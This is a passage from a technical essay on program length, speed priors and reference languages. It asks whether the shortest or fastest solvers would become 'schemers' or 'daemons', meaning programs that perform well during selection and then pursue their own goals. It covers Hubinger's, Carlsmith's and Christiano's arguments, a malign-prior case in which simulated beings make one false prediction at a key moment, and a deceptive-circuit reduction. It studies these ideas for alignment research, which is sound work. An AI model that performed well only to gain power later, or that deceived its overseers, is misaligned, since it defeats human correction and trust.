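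## Whether a short search program would have a goal of its own

The 300-bit path-finder searches internally, but it stops once it has returned a route and has no lasting goal of reaching exits. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless expect the shortest programs that solve sufficiently hard tasks to pursue goals that their designers did not intend.

### From a path-finder to a goal-directed program

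Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to get computers manufactured and the available actions are keystrokes, the routine might return keystrokes that would send emails and make payments. The routine itself only writes values into memory, so no computers get made unless something else types those keystrokes.

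To pursue exits in any setting, the path-finder would need a stored goal, code to recognise exits in other kinds of input, and a model of how its outputs affect the world. Each addition would lengthen the program without improving its answers on mazes, so a length penalty would remove them unless the task required them, as controlling a robot for months might.

Even a search with a fixed criterion may not pursue that criterion generally. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system returns the plan with the lowest estimated risk. They argue that a larger N would likely yield plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never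 operating, and would not lead the system to blackmail the administrators into cancelling operations.

### Describing a system by its goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that uses only a system's behaviour. A device description gives the output that follows each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that best serve it, allowing for some mistakes. In the general version, a description of l bits has a prior weight of 2^(−l). If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that all the device and agent descriptions together assign to the observed actions, and the two types start out equally likely, then

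P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

A simpler version of the test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the last move and the type of square ahead, while the agents headed for a balloon. When the system ran in circles, its moves took about 26 bits to encode as a device's and 54 as an agent's. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 26 and 16, making an agent about 940 times as likely. The test also favoured an agent when the system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classed a system as a device if the system turned whenever it met a wall.

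The test measures how briefly an observer can describe the behaviour, which may have little to do with the program's length. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose Go moves without looking ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a long list of weights, but describing it as trying to win at Go takes only a few words.

The agent description is short partly because the observer already has a planner and only has to specify the goal. But a program has to contain its own planner, so with a 300-bit planner and a 20-bit goal it takes about 320 bits, and a length penalty applies to all of them.

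### The simple-objectives argument

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argues that the shortest solver of a complex enough task would probably have an unintended goal. The argument starts from the claim that many short, powerful optimizers have very simple objectives, and that the shortest solver is likely to be one of them. Many of these optimizers would perform well during selection because being selected would let them act on their own objectives later. Few objectives match the designer's, especially among very simple ones, so the shortest solver's objective is probably different from the designer's.

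Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses the term "schemer" for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Extra test cases would not expose a schemer the way they expose an ordinary shortcut, because a schemer that knows which answers the selection process rewards can give them every time.

The compression argument concerns search in general, so it isn't enough to support the first premise. A schemer must know that a selection process exists and that its present answers affect its future opportunities. It must either store this knowledge, which adds bits to the program, or infer it from its inputs. A path-finder can't learn how it was selected from the plan of a maze, but a program given a large collection of human writing might be able to infer how it was selected.

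Cohen and Hutter argue that a program selected to imitate people does not need to know how its actions affect the outside world. During selection, it observes only effects inside the computation that produces each answer. A model of that computation alone explains those effects and is simpler than one that also connects the program's actions to the outside world. This argument is weaker for a program that controls a robot, since it can observe its actions changing its surroundings.

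The second premise requires a goal that extends beyond the current task. A program whose only goal is to solve the present maze gains nothing by waiting for a later opportunity. The goal must also survive selection. A search that enumerates programs returns the selected program unchanged, but gradient training keeps adjusting the network. Carlsmith notes that if training continues to simplify a schemer's goal, performing well may not protect that goal, which weakens the reason for scheming.

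Whether the third premise holds depends on the designer's objective. "Act in accordance with human values" may need a long description, but "get gold coins" does not. Carlsmith cites work by Hubinger and others suggesting that minimising errors in predicting the next token could be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, in which case replacing that objective would save few bits. Hubinger also cautions that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

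### How many bits a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith examines a simplified model, also from Hubinger, in which

program length = world model + search procedure + goal.

If every candidate has the same world model and search procedure, their description lengths differ only because of their goals. A schemer can have any goal that gives it reason to perform well, so the search can choose the simplest of many, whereas a program with the intended goal must encode that particular goal.

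To estimate the saving, Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter network uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network. But if its trainers reward honesty, a schemer has to understand the concept too, so the concept is already in the world model and the goal only has to point to it.

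If the world model kept its concepts in a numbered list, pointing to number 15 would take about 4 bits and pointing to number 125,355 about 17, so the simpler goal would save only about 13 bits. Even with 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Assuming one parameter per bit, Carlsmith therefore puts the likely saving at no more than about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

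A schemer's simpler goal might save 50 bits, which is a tiny share of a network, but under an exact length prior, all else equal, it would favour the schemer by about a quadrillion to 1. The same prior also penalises any extra code that scheming needs. Carlsmith notes that reasoning about reward and when to defect might add complexity. If this took 60 bits and the simpler goal saved 50, the schemer would be ten bits longer, and the prior would favour the program that doesn't scheme by 1,024 to 1. Neither figure is known for any real program, so we can't tell from this model which would be shorter.

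The argument also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal in some world model, strong selection for simplicity should favour it even if training were entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because the order in which a network learns may affect its goals. An exhaustive search does not train a program step by step, so the prediction is harder to dismiss there if the other premises hold.

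A program with a single simple goal is not necessarily a schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares schemers with programs that seek reward, selection or deployment for its own sake. Both kinds apply one goal in every context, and both can perform almost equally well in training. A description-length penalty could favour either kind over a program with several separate motives, without favouring schemers in particular.

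### Counting goals and counting programs

Another argument that training should usually produce a schemer is that many goals could motivate scheming, while few match the intended one. Belrose and Pope object that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never generalise. They cite a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them fail on other sums, yet trained networks do generalise.

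Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the essay's discussion, Hubinger and Steven Byrnes replied that the argument should count programs instead of functions. A fraction 2^(−L) of all long bit strings starts with a particular L-bit program, so counting strings produces the length prior.

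This answers the addition example. A full table of four-digit sums takes about 1.4 billion bits, and most functions have no description much shorter than their table. If an adding program takes 1,000 bits, it has vastly more weight than a typical function that matches addition only on the examples. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to goals. A program that contains "the goal is" and reads its goal from whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that also specifies helpfulness, and most random bits would specify a different goal.

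Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by suggesting that a network that overfits could output a constant for every new sum, which looks simpler than adding correctly. But that network would still have to store the 992 training answers, which take about 14,000 bits, or contain an adding rule plus code to recognise the training cases. Either way, its description is longer than the adding rule alone, so a length penalty does not favour it.

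Belrose replied that Solomonoff induction cannot be physically implemented, so its conclusions need not apply to gradient descent, which works very differently. This is a good objection to applying the argument to neural networks, but it is weaker against a program search that explicitly penalizes length, even if that search covers only some of the possible programs.

Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a summary of behaviour, and argue that a separate "goal slot" is inefficient because it requires information irrelevant to the current goal. These doubts about goals apply to programs as well as functions. Wentworth's general planner saves bits because its goal can be replaced, but each subproblem supplies only a temporary goal, so the saving does not show that the program would have a permanent goal of its own.

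A commenter on the essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) that trained a player on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The player learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Byrnes answered that such players were far from capable of scheming. The experiment therefore concerns an ordinary shortcut, not a program that performs well in order to be selected.

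*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to raise a more general problem. Suppose one draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. The proportion of schemers among possible minds likewise depends on how one samples the minds. A length prior determines this proportion once someone has chosen a reference language, but a different language can give a different proportion.

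### Agents inside a simulated universe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the Solomonoff prior contains programs that could influence its users. Such a program need not have a goal written in its code. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains that the rules of a lawful universe may take very few bits to specify. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, has simple rules but can produce rich patterns.

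If a program simulates such a universe for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. Their intelligence doesn't make the program longer, because it develops as the program runs. They might infer that someone elsewhere uses the Solomonoff prior to make decisions, and arrange for their universe's output to match that person's observations. After predicting correctly for a long time, they could make a false prediction at an important moment to influence a decision for their own ends.

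Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) calls the predictor's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. A program that models Predictoria directly has to specify that world's laws and starting conditions, and where in it the observations come from. The rival program specifies Adversaria's laws and starting conditions, and where in Adversaria its inhabitants simulate the observations.

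Wyeth originally rejected the argument because Adversaria also has to locate the right part of Predictoria. A conversation with Sam Eisenstat and others partly changed Wyeth's mind. The Solomonoff prior does not specify that the observations belong to someone using a computer, so an honest program has to distinguish that person's sensor from places such as dust clouds and the insides of stars. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they can ignore those places. If this shortened the description of the location by 80 bits, the rival program could use up to 80 extra bits to describe Adversaria and still be no longer than the honest one.

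Cohen and Hutter object that this advantage does not require simulated beings. If the beings choose worlds to imitate from some distribution over important decision-makers, a program could sample from that distribution directly. They argue that this program would be shorter, because intelligent beings would not necessarily choose such an abstract and resource-intensive project. A possible reply is that the beings could invent a better strategy than direct sampling without making the program longer.

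Wyeth lists further obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, develop intelligent life fairly quickly, and have enough computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other mathematical universes, and may need to coordinate with rival simulators. Each time an expected intervention does not happen, the hypothesis loses probability. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, though the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

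Solomonoff's error bound does not rule out the threat, because it does not limit when the errors occur. A commenter on Wyeth's essay observes that a program with its own aims could predict well on average and save its errors for important occasions. The predictor would discard that program after a false prediction, but a decision based on the prediction might already have done harm. The whole argument also assumes that the search does not penalize running time, because the program has to simulate a universe until intelligent life appears and acts.

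### Imitators without long-term aims

For a more ordinary task, such as predicting what people will write, we can compare how much code different programs would add to a shared world model. A myopic imitator predicts a person's next response without considering its later consequences. If the world model already contains a routine for human responses, the imitator's extra code needs to name that routine, the context, the person and the input. At 15 bits per name, this takes 60 bits.

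A schemer needs the same routine to work out which response will score well. It also needs a planner, a long-term goal, a description of its situation and a rule for when to stop imitating. If each of these four additions is also a 15-bit name, the schemer takes 120 bits, and the length prior favours the imitator by 2^60 to 1. Cohen and Hutter make a related point about neural networks, that during training the scheming part of such a program only approves the imitator's output, which something much simpler could do.

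Mistakes could change the result. If correcting each wrong response takes 20 bits, the imitator loses its 60-bit lead after three mistakes. A schemer could avoid some of these mistakes by modelling how the training data were collected, including the labellers' errors. A myopic program could do this too, if it predicted the contents of the training set instead of human responses. It would have no long-term goal, but its answers to questions outside that set could be very poor.

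Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument from Krueger (2019) that doing something optimally is often a simpler concept than doing it as a human would. Human behaviour includes many suboptimal actions, and an imitator has to account for them all. Suppose a perfect chess player takes 500 bits to describe and a model that correctly predicts human moves takes 5,300. With 30 legal moves per position, correcting the perfect player's prediction takes about 4.9 bits each time a human plays differently. After about 980 such moves, the human model gives the shorter total description, even without counting the bits that identify which moves to correct.

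These comparisons would change if the names had different lengths. An efficient code gives short names to parts that a program uses often, so the imitator's human-response routine might take fewer than 15 bits. A learner that had read many descriptions of a particular planning method might also represent it as a single concept. Forty bits are enough to identify one concept among a trillion, so that name could be shorter than the 60 bits needed for four 15-bit instructions.

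## How the choice of language decides what counts as short

Whether a name takes 15 bits or 40 depends on the reference language, and so does every other length compared so far. Any two universal languages (those that can express every computable procedure) give lengths that differ by at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters little when the data are long enough. For programs of tens or hundreds of bits, however, it can decide which of two programs is shorter.

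### The invariance theorem

Suppose A and B are universal languages. Someone can then write an interpreter for B in A, which is a program that reads any B program and carries it out. If the interpreter takes c bits, putting it in front of a B program of l bits gives an A program of l + c bits with the same output. For every string x, therefore,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. An interpreter for A written in B, of length d, gives the same inequality in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so c and d are the same for every string. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered this result independently in the 1960s.

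Suppose that in language A, the shortest program for one behaviour is g bits shorter than the shortest program for another. In B, the shortest program for the first behaviour can be at most d bits longer than in A, and the shortest for the second at most c bits shorter. The order is certain to stay the same only if g is greater than c + d. An interpreter for a large practical language can take millions of bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that a 50-bit lead in A will hold in B.

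Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that how reassuring the theorem is depends on whether one fixes the languages or the sequence first. For two fixed languages, the complexities per digit converge as the sequence grows, but if one fixes the sequence and then chooses the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". Program search is the second case, because its data are finite and its designer chooses the language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* likewise warns that the constant becomes negligible only as the data become more complex, and recommends flexible priors that are not too specialised to one machine.

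### When "search" is a single instruction

In the earlier maze example, a path-finder takes 300 bits and a stored route of 200 turns takes 200 bits, so the length prior favours the route by 2^100 to 1. Suppose a designer adds a built-in search routine to the language. A program that starts with 0 calls the routine, and the bits after the 0 specify the moves and the goal. If a program starts with 1, the rest of it runs as it would have in the original language. The stored route now takes 201 bits because of the added 1. If the path-finder now takes 20 bits, the prior favours it by 2^181 to 1.

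A designer could instead build in dead-end filling, the direct rule that solves mazes without loops by blocking off dead ends. If this rule takes 250 bits in the bare language, each of the three languages selects a different program for the same maze:

| Language | Path-finder (bits) | Dead-end filling (bits) | Stored route (bits) | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 300 | 250 | 200 | Stored route |
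| With built-in search | 20 | 251 | 201 | Path-finder |
| With built-in dead-end filling | 301 | 20 | 201 | Dead-end filling |

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. An interpreter for the second language, written in the bare language, has to contain the search routine, so it takes nearly 300 bits, which is enough to account for the whole reversal.

### A language that misleads an ideal agent

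*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage a bad language can do to AIXI, an idealised agent. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight based on its description length and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their "dogmatic" prior starts with any fixed policy, even a poor one. It assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A small share of the weight, about ε, stays on the ordinary mixture of environments. If ε is 0.001, the agent expects a reward of at most about 0.001 from deviating, so it will stick to the policy if it expects more than that from following it. In one of their examples, the policy predicts only every third binary digit correctly and receives an average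 reward of 1/3, while random guessing would receive 1/2.

The agent never corrects the mistake from experience, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions as long as it obeys, so their relative weights don't change. A shortcut that agrees with the intended rule on every training case survives selection for the same reason. Someone running a program search can add a case on which the shortcut and the rule differ, but the dogmatic agent never takes the action that would distinguish the punishing environment from the ordinary mixture.

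Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior that makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. They concluded that AIXI's optimality is relative to the language. Extra exploration can help, but the method they discuss requires actions that the agent considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* objected that an agent with a good prior doesn't need forced exploration, and that exploration isn't enough to fix a bad prior because some harmful possibilities might remain afterward.

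### Solomonoff's theory and Occam's razor

Solomonoff's predictor favours sequences with short descriptions, and it provably converges on the right probabilities for any computable source. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues against researchers who take this as a proof that simplicity leads to truth.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that two ways of building a predictor produce exactly the same set of predictors. The first is to choose a universal language and weight programs by their length in it. The second is to weight the hypotheses directly, using any weights that a computer can approximate from below, provided that every hypothesis a computer can approximate from below gets some weight. Any weighting that meets these conditions, even one chosen with no thought of simplicity, is therefore also a preference for short programs in some language.

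The guarantee of convergence holds for every such weighting, because it requires only that the true source have some weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the guarantee comes from assuming a computable source, so a preference for simplicity adds nothing to it. Solomonoff first considered the dependence on a language a serious flaw, but later accepted the choice of language as a form of prior information.

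Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter extends the argument to practical methods. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code, so every computable predictor is biased towards simplicity by some measure. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no content until someone specifies the measure.

This criticism rules out using Solomonoff's theorem to show that a short program is more likely to be right regardless of the language it is written in. It does not affect the Occam bound, which holds for any code fixed in advance. Sterkenburg says that the argument has no direct bearing on MDL, which Solomonoff's theory only partly inspired.

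### Looking for a natural language

A common reply is that the troublesome languages are contrived and a natural one would avoid the problem. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. In his scheme, universal computers emulate one another at random, and the long-run share of time spent on each computer would measure its naturalness. But no stable set of shares exists. An Alignment Forum post with the same title notes that the scheme penalised computers that are hard to simulate but not those that are bad at simulating others. Changing the probabilities avoided Müller's more direct counterexample, but a later draft by two other researchers extended the negative result to all schemes of this kind with nonzero probabilities.

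Another proposal is to accept only languages that have short interpreters to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculated these lengths for their bad languages and found that they can be short. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic language needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard one. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is very short. The proposal also still requires someone to choose the standard language.

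Fixing the language before seeing the data stops a designer from tailoring it to the answers, but it does not make the choice neutral. A designer who expects mazes could add either search or dead-end filling to the language in advance, and the Occam bound would hold in both cases.

### Weights and domain-specific languages

Even the format of a number is a choice of language. In the fraction code that Abudy and colleagues use, 1/10 is short, although binary floating-point cannot represent it exactly. If every weight instead takes 32 bits, 1/10 is no shorter than any other number.

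Whether training makes a network longer can depend on how its weights are encoded. In the gradient-training experiment on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, the correct network's weights initially took about 274 bits when written as fractions. After training without a penalty, they took 5,524 bits, although the code length of the test strings hardly changed. At 32 bits per weight, the network's length would have stayed the same, because training did not alter its structure.

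In that study, Abudy and colleagues also chose the building blocks for each task. For strings with two kinds of bracket, they allowed operations including multiplication, rounding down and taking the remainder after division by 3. The building blocks included the special functions that the correct network used, so MDL's success there partly reflects a language suited to the answer.

Designers of domain-specific languages deliberately choose operations that keep useful programs short. FlashFill, which fills in spreadsheet columns from a few examples, has operations for extracting part of a text and for locating a position by the patterns on either side. The original FlashFill paper argued that a general-purpose language would allow functions to combine in unintuitive ways and produce undesirable programs.

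In *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025) turn this design work into a search problem. They start with a set of learning problems, each with training and test cases, and look for a language in which the smallest expressions that fit the training cases also fit the test cases. In such a language, a shortcut must be either impossible to express or longer than a correct solution. In the earlier spreadsheet example, "the first number" would have to be shorter than "the last four characters".

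An algorithm can provably find such a language, or establish that none exists, for a broad class of base languages when size is measured by expression depth. The guarantee covers only the problems used to build the language, so a new problem could still have a shortcut that is short in that language.

### Languages that grow with experience

In library learning, the system itself changes the language. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, introduced a system that alternates between solving tasks and revising its library of routines. It chooses the library that minimises

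bits for the library + bits for all the solutions, rewritten using the library.

A two-part code for both the language and the programs counts the bits that define each routine, so a new routine has to save more bits across the solutions than its definition takes. For example, a search routine might take 280 bits to define, and each program that uses it might take 20. For one task, the total is 300 bits, which is more than a 200-bit stored route. For two tasks that need separate programs, the total is 320 bits, compared with 400 for two stored routes, so the routine is worth adding.

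DreamCoder also trains a neural network to suggest which routines a new task will need. On a set of 109 list-processing tasks, it built a library of about 20 operations. One returns the nth largest element of a list and uses routines the system had learned earlier. With this library, a list-sorting program needs five function calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search in that language would take more than 10^72 years to find it. The language therefore affects which programs a search can find as well as how it ranks them.

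*VeriBase* (2026) describes several successors. Stitch finds shared routines more efficiently, and LILO combines it with a language model that helps write the programs. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver build libraries of proved lemmas instead of code.

A library that compresses past solutions may not suit future tasks. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*. They had 60 people build patterns on a 10-by-10 grid and let them save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. In one experiment, each pattern extended an earlier one. In the other, each group of four patterns shared a hidden component, so a person who recognised it could use it for the rest of the group.

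Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared the helpers people chose to save with the choices of two kinds of model. A DreamCoder-style model saved the helpers that would have shortened past solutions most, while other models used GPT-5.2 to write programs and choose helpers. Neither approach accounted for people's choices, which were consistent with saving helpers that would shorten future solutions. A library is therefore also a guess about future tasks, and it can shorten past solutions without shortening later ones.

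### Language models as codes

When a language model's probabilities serve as the code, standard algorithms can be very short. If a path-finder has 300 tokens and the model gives each an average probability of about 0.95, it takes about 22 bits. A random route of 200 turns still takes about 200 bits if the model has never seen it. Such a model therefore has much the same effect as the language with built-in search, although nobody added a search instruction by hand.

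The model's training data may also have included the maze and its solution. The stored route could then take only a few bits, and the code would no longer be independent of the data. A test of length penalties with a language model therefore needs tasks created after the model's training.

### What survives a change of language

The classical answer still holds in that the Occam bound is valid in each of these languages, but the bound is useful only in languages that suit the task. The case against lookup tables also holds up when the language changes, if there are enough examples. With 100 mazes, the path-finder was 4,700 bits shorter than the table, and a change of language could reverse this only if the two interpreters together took at least 4,700 bits.

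The case for shortcuts depends more on the language. The 20-bit proxy in the earlier example was 40 bits shorter than the true rule, and one well-chosen instruction could remove that difference. Krogmeier and Madhusudan's method searches for languages that remove such differences, but an arbitrary language could just as easily favour the proxy.

The claim that internal search is shorter than a direct rule is even more sensitive to the choice of language, because it rests on small differences between unknown lengths. The arguments about goals have the same weakness. In the earlier example of a schemer, the outcome depended on a difference of 10 bits, which is far too small for the invariance theorem to guarantee that it holds in other languages. Those arguments need evidence about the particular language or learning system.

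### Separating length from language

Researchers could isolate the effect of length by scoring a fixed set of candidate programs, including stored routes, dead-end fillers and path-finders, in several languages. They would use the three maze languages in the table, plus a control language whose built-in routine is useless for mazes, and try several weights on length in each. The set would stay fixed because a new language can also change which programs a search finds, as DreamCoder's sorting program showed.

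The training mazes would have no loops, so dead-end filling and search would both solve them. The test mazes would have loops, where dead-end filling fails. If length itself matters, a heavier penalty should shift selection in the same direction in all four languages, for example from stored routes to programs that solve new mazes. If the language matters more, changing the built-in routine should change which program is selected, even at the same penalty.

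A further condition would keep the same set of lengths but assign them to the candidates at random. If the programs selected this way did just as well on new mazes, their success could not be due to the match between short descriptions and useful methods.

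## Whether charging for running time changes the answer

A length penalty ignores running time, whatever language is used to measure length. This favours the path-finder, which is short only because it works out the route each time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour programs that store such results instead. Whether it does depends on how steeply the penalty rises with time.

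### The maze priced by Kt

Levin's Kt measure adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In the earlier maze with a route of 1,000 turns, the stored route took 1,000 bits and the path-finder took 300. Suppose printing the route takes 1,000 steps, and the path-finder visits a million squares at one step each. A cruder path-finder, also 300 bits long, tries all 2^1000 possible routes and spends 1,000 steps checking each.

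| Program | Length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Added for time (bits) | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Path-finder that marks squares | 300 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 320 |
| Path-finder that tries every route | 300 | 2^1000 × 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,310 |

Charging for running time barely reduces the advantage of the path-finder that marks squares. It beats any stored route of more than 300 turns under length alone, and any route of 312 turns or more under Kt. The brute-force version scores 300 bits worse than the stored route under Kt. Searching all strings of r bits takes up to 2^r attempts, and the logarithm of 2^r is r, so the search adds as many bits to the score as storing a route would, and the program's own code adds another 300.

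Christiano considered the search for a program with some property that is brief to state and quick to check. Suppose the property takes 100 bits to state, but the shortest reasonably fast program that has it takes 1,000. With a generous time limit and a penalty on length alone, the search could select a program of little more than 100 bits that encodes the property, searches for a program that has it, and runs whatever it finds. If this inner search is brute force, a penalty on running time like the one in Kt prevents this. Each bit that the program finds by search instead of storing doubles its running time, which cancels the saving in length. Christiano therefore described the speed prior as calibrated so that brute-force inner search never wins.

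This calibration requires a prior that penalizes length once. Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalizes it twice, so one extra bit of program length adds the same penalty as quadrupling the running time. Under that prior, the total penalty is 2,010 bits for the stored route and 1,610 bits for the brute-force path-finder, so the prior favors the path-finder.

Christiano also considered a charge at this rate and concluded that it would select a program that searches under the ordinary speed prior. A search that charges too little for time can thus select a program that runs its own search with a higher charge for time.

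### Why efficient search escapes the charge

Under Kt, running 2^100 times longer adds only 100 bits to a program's penalty, so Christiano considers the speed prior little different from a preference for short programs. In one of his examples, a local search fills in a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps, which adds about 500 bits to the penalty, half as many as storing the program would.

Kt changes which searches win. A heuristic that takes h bits to write is worth including if it makes the program more than 2^h times faster. Bogosort needs about 2.4 × 10^18 random shuffles on average to sort a 20-item list, at 20 steps each, so its running time adds about 65 bits. A method that sorts the list in 400 steps adds only about 9 bits for time, so it wins even if its code is 56 bits longer. A 40-bit heuristic that only halves the running time saves one bit, so it would be left out.

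*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that learning from past data speeds up a universal search by a factor whose logarithm is the information that the data share with the solution. Data that share 500 bits with a solution can therefore make the search 2^500 times faster. If the program had to store those 500 bits, the extra length would cancel the gain. The path-finder avoids this extra length because it receives the plan of the maze as input.

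Charging for running time also hardly changes the comparison between search and direct rules. Dead-end filling took 250 bits in the bare language, 50 fewer than the path-finder. The path-finder would have to run about 10^15 times faster than dead-end filling to make up that difference under Kt.

### Charging only for computation

The opposite extreme is to ignore code length and count only the work the code does. Researchers often study this case with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A program can repeat one line a thousand times, but a circuit needs a thousand copies of the corresponding gates. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates.

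In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that the number of gates in a circuit is a kind of description length. Running time alone cannot define a prior over programs, because infinitely many programs can stop within ten steps and their equal weights would add up to infinity. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, so a prior based on circuit size needs no separate length term.

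For a single maze, this penalty favours the stored route. A circuit can output 1,000 fixed turns with about 1,000 gates. A straightforward path-finding circuit needs several gates per square for each round of marking, so a maze with a million squares and up to a million rounds requires more than 10^12 gates. A table of routes would stay smaller until it covered roughly a billion mazes, though a more efficient path-finding circuit would lower that number.

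Penalizing running time can remove internal search, but it can also remove general solvers. Hubinger gives the example of a simulation of spheres bouncing in a box. If spheres collide only with close neighbours during training, the shortest program still contains a general rule for any two spheres. A faster program checks only those neighbouring pairs, so it fails once the spheres mix. A fast program may also replace a loop with just enough copies of its contents to handle the training cases, and then fail on any case that needs more.

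The intended rule may also be short but slow. Hubinger notes that the equations of the standard model of particle physics fit on a page, but quantum systems are hard to simulate. A strong penalty on running time would count against such a rule even if it were true. More varied training cases would expose many of the fast shortcuts, just as they do short ones.

### Can a minimal circuit be a daemon?

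In 2018, Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a program that predicts well in service of its own goals. For example, it might have worked out that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions, it might use its predictions to pursue those goals at the user's expense. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, and attributed it to "too much compute". He suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves a daemon.

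Intuitively, a daemon does unnecessary work. Suppose a circuit uses 10,000 gates to decide whether to predict well, and the answer is yes in every case that counts towards selection. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" leaves the performance unchanged and makes the circuit 10,000 gates smaller. The original was therefore not minimal, and the new circuit can never decide to predict badly.

This works if the question occupies a separate part of the circuit with a recognisable output. Christiano saw that the reasoning might instead be mixed into the rest of the computation. In the extreme case, cryptographic obfuscation could hide it so well that no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still solved the problem. That rules out the most obvious kind of proof, a practical method for removing the daemon, but a smaller circuit may still exist, which is all the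 conjecture needs.

The intuition also covers only programs that perform well as a means to something else. One reader suggested considering a minimal circuit that does as well as humans at leaving descendants in a certain range of environments. Such a circuit might save computation by pursuing useful subgoals directly, such as eating tasty food, and it would keep pursuing them in other environments. It has no reasoning about whether to perform well that could be removed, because its goal is itself a computational shortcut.

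### Hubinger's reduction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger answered Christiano's question with a conditional argument about tasks that come with data to learn from, such as classifying an image given some labelled images. The smallest single circuit that can do many such tasks might contain a learning procedure, which finds a model that fits the examples and then runs it.

The learning procedure that takes the least computation may not find the fastest model. Suppose one model takes a million steps to find and 1,000 to run, while another takes a billion steps to find and only 10 to run. If the circuit uses the model once, the total is about a million steps for the slower model and a billion for the faster one. The faster model takes fewer steps in total only after about a million uses. A penalty on total computation therefore favours models that are easy to find, and Hubinger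 expects those to be simple. His argument that the simplest solvers tend to have unintended goals would then apply to the model inside the circuit.

The formal version treats each task as a Markov decision process, with states, available actions, a reward for each action, and probabilities for the starting state and for each move between states. V_T(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task T. Hubinger starts with a set of tasks and takes the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B. He assumes that this circuit learns a policy for each task and then runs it, and that the policy it learns on one of the tasks, T_bad, is deceptive.

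The next step merges the whole set into one task, T*. Each run of T* draws one of the original tasks at random, with equal probabilities, and then proceeds exactly as that task would. The expected reward of any policy on T* is therefore its average over the original set:

V_T*(π) = average of V_T(π) over all tasks T in the set.

A circuit reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches B on average over the set, so the smallest circuit is the same in both cases. Hubinger counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in any state. T* contains all the states of T_bad, so the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

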